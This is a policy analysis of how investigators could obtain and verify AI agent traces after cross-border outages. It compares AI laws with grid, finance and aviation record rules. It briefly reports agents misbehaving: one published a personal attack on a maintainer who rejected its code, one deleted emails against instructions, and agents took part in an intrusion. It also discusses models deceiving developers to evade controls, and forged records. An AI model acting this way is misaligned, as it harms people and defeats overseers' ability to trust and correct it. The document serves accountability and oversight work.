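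Article 19 requires the company that provides a high-risk system to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use one. Six months would have covered the April incident that Anthropic found in July, but it may be too short if an attacker plants false memories in an agent gradually. Sardianos and colleagues also note that these duties assume a single operator with its own logs. When agents from several firms cause harm together, no firm has the whole record.

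None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them that summer because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The duty to report serious incidents under Article 73 of the EU AI Act keeps its original start date, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. But the amended Article 113 postpones the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, it is unclear who has to report.

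Once the duty takes full effect, providers will normally have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The European Commission's text of *Article 73* shortens this to 10 days if someone has died and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the Act's definition, the disruption must also be irreversible, so a payment network that fails for a day and then recovers might not qualify. A break-in that causes none of the listed harms doesn't qualify either.

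After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. That gives the authorities a chance to ask for an untouched copy, but Article 73 does not require the provider to keep one. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in 2025. AI Investigations, a website for people who investigate AI incidents, notes that Article 73 requires an investigation without specifying how to conduct it.

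Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. Signatories to the EU's code of practice include the chain of events and a root cause analysis in their reports. The code acknowledges that companies cannot reconstruct all of this information afterwards. But the code covers model developers, and the trace may belong to a different company that runs the agents.

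### Incident reports in California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law doesn't require a company that only runs agents on someone else's model to report incidents.

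New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the final version, signed in March 2026, as closer to California's law than earlier drafts were, with some of the same key definitions. Section 1422 requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the law covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York.

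Both states ask for the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Neither state's reporting rule requires developers to keep or hand over traces or messages between agents.

Few outages would meet California's definition of a critical safety incident. Most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in property damage. Lost sales during an outage may not count as property damage. The Hugging Face intrusion might not have qualified either. The closest category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI could have disputed that it did.

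### What power companies and financial firms have to record

Power companies and financial firms have much stricter rules, many of which followed investigations that lacked good records. After the 2003 blackout, the joint task force recommended recorders with synchronised clocks. The North American reliability standard PRC-002, in the version that took effect in 2016, requires them at selected points on the grid, chosen largely by how much current would flow in a short circuit. Their clocks must be accurate to within two milliseconds. Companies must keep the data retrievable for ten days, supply it within 30 days of a request, and use standard file formats. If a recorder breaks, the owner has 90 days to repair it or submit a plan for doing so. Companies did not have to comply fully until 2022.

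The flash crash of May 2010 led to a similar change in American finance. Regulators had to piece together what happened from the separate records of many exchanges and firms. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. Exchanges and brokers report every order for shares and listed options by the next morning, including each change, cancellation and transfer to another firm. The database can link these reports so regulators can follow an order from firm to firm. Brokers' clocks must be within 50 milliseconds of the national time standard.

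Disputes over cost and privacy helped delay broker reporting until 2020. In 2025 the SEC stopped requiring names, addresses and birth years for most individual customers. The audit trail also leaves out futures, the market where the 2010 crash began and where Sarao placed his false orders. If a rule covered only some kinds of agent platform, its records could likewise miss the start of an outage.

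European rules in force since 2018 require investment firms to identify the person or algorithm responsible for each decision to trade and for executing the trade. As first adopted, the rules required the fastest trading firms to keep their clocks accurate to within 100 microseconds. Trading venues must keep their order records for five years.

| What investigators need | These AI laws | Grid and finance rules |
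|---|---|---|
| Whose agent acted | No specific field | The customer behind each order (US); the person or algorithm responsible (EU) |
| Messages between agents | No explicit requirement | Orders passed between firms (US) |
| What the agent read | Specified only for biometric searches | No equivalent |
| Accurate clocks | No set accuracy | 2 milliseconds (grid), 50 milliseconds (US brokers), 0.1 milliseconds (fastest EU traders) |
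| Retention | Six months for high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Ten days (grid), five years (EU trading venues) |
| A copy the firm can't later change | No requirement | A central database receives reports the next morning (US) |

Several of these features would work for agents, including identifiers that follow a request from firm to firm and a named principal for every action. Platforms could record failed and withdrawn requests as well as successful ones, as brokers report cancelled orders. Clocks accurate to 50 milliseconds would usually be enough, because most agents take seconds to decide what to do. Regulators could follow the grid standard and start where a failure would do the most damage, such as the largest platforms and the services most agents use.

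Finance rules don't require a record of why a trader or algorithm acted, which investigators of an agent failure would need. An order has a price, a quantity and a few other fixed fields, whereas an agent may act on a long email. A central body should receive only the fingerprints of what agents read, to protect privacy. Financial regulators can shut a broker out of the market for failing to report, but in most countries anyone can run an agent without a licence.

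### What agent companies do in practice

Agent companies publish little about their logs. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, examined 30 prominent agents. Twelve gave customers either no way to monitor usage or only a notice when they reached a limit. For many of the agents sold to businesses, the researchers could not tell from public documents whether anyone could monitor individual traces. These companies may keep good logs without describing them, but investigators will struggle to request specific records if they don't know which ones exist.

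Published investigations are also rare. When AI Investigations last reviewed its files in June 2026, it had three detailed cases and had found no published formal investigation of any of them. The cases were hand-picked, and nobody seems to have done a systematic count.

In one case, a volunteer who maintains Matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts, rejected an agent's proposed change in February. The agent then researched the volunteer and published a personal attack. Nobody has reliably identified who ran the agent or established how much it did on its own. In another case, an agent deleted a researcher's emails after being told not to act. The most common explanation is that the agent's software dropped the instruction when it shortened the agent's context, but this account comes from the agent's owner, and nobody else has examined the evidence.

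The Hugging Face intrusion in July was an exception, with several published investigations, but the victim was famous and a developer admitted its part. A small platform whose agents had helped disrupt a foreign port would have less reason to publish anything.

AI Investigations also reports that there is no standard way to preserve an agent's session, its context at the moment of failure, or the tool calls it made. Under its own guide, responders should try the least destructive step first. They should cancel the agent's credentials, then disconnect it, then suspend it, and shut it down only if those steps fail.

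### Getting records from another country

Suppose German investigators want traces from an American platform after an outage. The quickest way to get them is to ask the platform. Hugging Face and OpenAI exchanged evidence within days, without a court order. But a platform can refuse, or send only what helps its case. American law also generally bars companies that store or carry people's communications from voluntarily giving the contents to a foreign government. It is unclear how far this ban covers conversations with an agent. Investigators can often avoid the problem by asking the agent's principal, who can request the records or consent to their release.

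If the platform refuses, investigators have several ways to compel it.

| Route | How long it takes | What it requires | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation request under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime | Often days; the data is then safe for at least 60 days | A criminal investigation | It saves the data but doesn't deliver it |
| Mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to collect evidence | About ten months on average in the United States, by a 2013 estimate | Normally a criminal investigation | Either government can delay or refuse |
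| Order under a CLOUD Act agreement | Usually faster, because it goes straight to the company | A serious crime | Partner countries cannot target Americans or people in the United States |
| Order under the EU's e-Evidence Regulation | Ten days, or eight hours in an emergency | A criminal investigation | It covers only certain kinds of service |

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets American authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction wherever the data is stored. It also allows agreements that let other countries demand data directly from American companies. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. Countries can't use these agreements to target Americans, including companies incorporated in the United States. A British investigator could therefore use the agreement to get the traces of a French customer's agents from an American platform, but not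 those of an American customer's agents.

The e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. It lets authorities in one EU country send an order directly to a provider's representative in another, and it covers foreign companies that offer services in the EU. An order for the contents of messages usually requires a suspected crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years, though attacks on computer systems qualify separately. Authorities can also order a provider to preserve data for 60 days and can extend this by 30 days.

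The regulation covers communication services and services for which storing users' data is a defining feature. A cloud company that hosts an agent's files would probably be covered. An agent platform might argue that storage is incidental to what it sells. A provider can also object that complying with the order would break another country's law, and a court may then have to decide.

These routes work best between friendly countries. China and Russia have not joined the Budapest Convention. Chinese law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. If a Chinese platform hands over its traces, a suspicious government may assume Chinese officials have edited them.

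### When nobody suspects a crime

All four compulsory routes in the table normally require a suspected crime. Investigators can easily meet that requirement in the first days, when an outage may well look like an attack. Hugging Face had found stolen passwords and hostile code, so the police had good grounds to investigate even though nobody had ordered the intrusion.

The difficulty comes later, or when agents used valid logins for ordinary tasks. European law on attacks against computer systems generally requires that someone acted intentionally and without permission. Britain's law also covers some reckless acts, but the person must have known that the act was unauthorised. Evidence of an accident therefore weakens investigators' legal case for demanding more records. They may lose access to foreign records before they can show that the agents' interaction was enough to cause the outage.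 This is a good reason to send preservation requests early and to ask for the records needed to prove an accident as well as an attack.

Under the amended AI Act, the EU's AI Office can order a company to keep data and provide access to its AI systems, and can inspect its premises in the EU, even when no crime is involved. These powers cover many systems for which the same company, or group of companies, developed both the agent and the model. But the orders must help the AI Office check compliance with the Act, which imposes few duties on ordinary commercial agents. The Office may also use the information only for the purposes of the Act, so it could not simply pass a trace to foreign outage investigators.

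The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, is closer to what investigators need. It requires operators of important services, including cloud companies, to report significant disruptions whatever the cause. Operators must send a first warning within 24 hours, stating whether they suspect a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. In a final report, normally due a month later, they must give the likely root cause. Investigators can use these reports to find out whom to approach, but the reports don't include traces from agent platforms that fall outside the directive.

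A victim can also sue. Courts in many countries can ask one another for evidence in civil cases, and American federal courts can order people and companies in the United States to provide evidence for foreign proceedings. But the victim generally has to know whom to sue, and the process is slow. The EU withdrew a proposed law that would have made it easier for claimants to show that an AI system had caused their loss. There are therefore some ways to compel evidence after a pure accident, but none is both quick and usable for any platform in any country.

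Aviation has better rules for investigating across borders. When an airliner crashes, international rules require the country where it happened to investigate, whether or not anyone suspects a crime. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, can each send a representative. The purpose is to prevent accidents rather than assign blame. A separate EU law requires aviation staff to report dangerous events, protects them from punishment in most cases and requires identifying details to be removed from the reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests a similar approach for AI incidents. A treaty for outages could let each affected country send an investigator to the platforms involved, but governments would have to agree on it before a dispute arose.

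### Persuading a government that distrusts the firm

Suppose container ports in China stop working, and an American platform says its customers' agents accidentally overloaded the booking system. Chinese officials may suspect that the platform is covering for an American intelligence agency. Several measures can make the platform's account more credible, though each leaves a serious doubt.

The platform could point to fingerprints of its records that it published before the outage. If Chinese officials had saved their own copies of the fingerprints, they could check that nobody had rewritten the records after the dispute began. The strongest doubt is that a state planning an attack through one of its own companies could put false entries in the records during the attack. The published fingerprints would then make the forgery look more authentic.

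Sardianos and colleagues accept that investigators can expose a dishonest recorder only when its records contradict another organisation's. The ports' own traffic logs would therefore matter a great deal, because Chinese officials would already have them and wouldn't need to trust an American company. If the platform's traces matched details in those logs that the company had never seen, its account would be much harder to dismiss. The logs still couldn't show what the agents' principals had asked for.

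Neutral examiners could inspect the rest. OpenAI let staff from METR and Redwood Research study its agents, but a Chinese official might not consider two American organisations neutral. A panel chosen by both governments would be more convincing, especially if its members could copy data directly from the platform's systems instead of receiving a selection of it. The panel could still examine only the systems it knew about.

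The loss of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shows the limits of neutral examination. Iranian forces shot down the aircraft in January 2020, killing 176 people. Iran eventually sent the flight recorders to France, where specialists read them that July with representatives of several other countries present. This settled what the recorders contained but not why the missiles had been fired, and Canada and Ukraine rejected Iran's explanation of human error.

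Several parties could test the platform's claim about causation by replaying the incident. Each government could choose which agents to remove and use its own simulation of the booking system. If American, Chinese and neutral teams all found that the ordinary customer tasks were enough to overload the ports, an error or trick in one team's software would be unlikely to explain the result. False inputs would still mislead every team, and the teams would also need proof that the platform had supplied the model it was running at the time.

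Few companies would give a rival state a copy of a valuable model. The teams could instead send their tests to a secure site running the model and receive only the results. The Chinese team would then have to trust whoever controlled the site. Joint control of the machines would reduce this problem, but the companies and both governments would have to agree to it.

Platforms will also want to protect the secrets in their traces, including any working attack code that a foreign government could reuse. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that fear of exposing secrets can lead companies to report less, and compares this with the difficulty of verifying the ban on biological weapons.

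A platform could reveal only selected entries and prove that they match the published fingerprints. Chinese officials could choose the entries at random so that the platform could not pick only those that helped its case. If someone had falsified 1 percent of a million entries, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time, although the officials would still have to recognise it as false. But they would almost certainly miss a single hidden instruction, as they would with a sample of sandboxes.

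Officials would do better to start with the requests that reached the ports and trace each one back through the platform's records. The platform would have to disclose every entry on those paths, however embarrassing. A neutral examiner could read the most sensitive ones and report only whether they contained an order or an outsider's instruction. The Chinese government would then be relying on the examiner's word about the entries most likely to show that somebody intended the outage.
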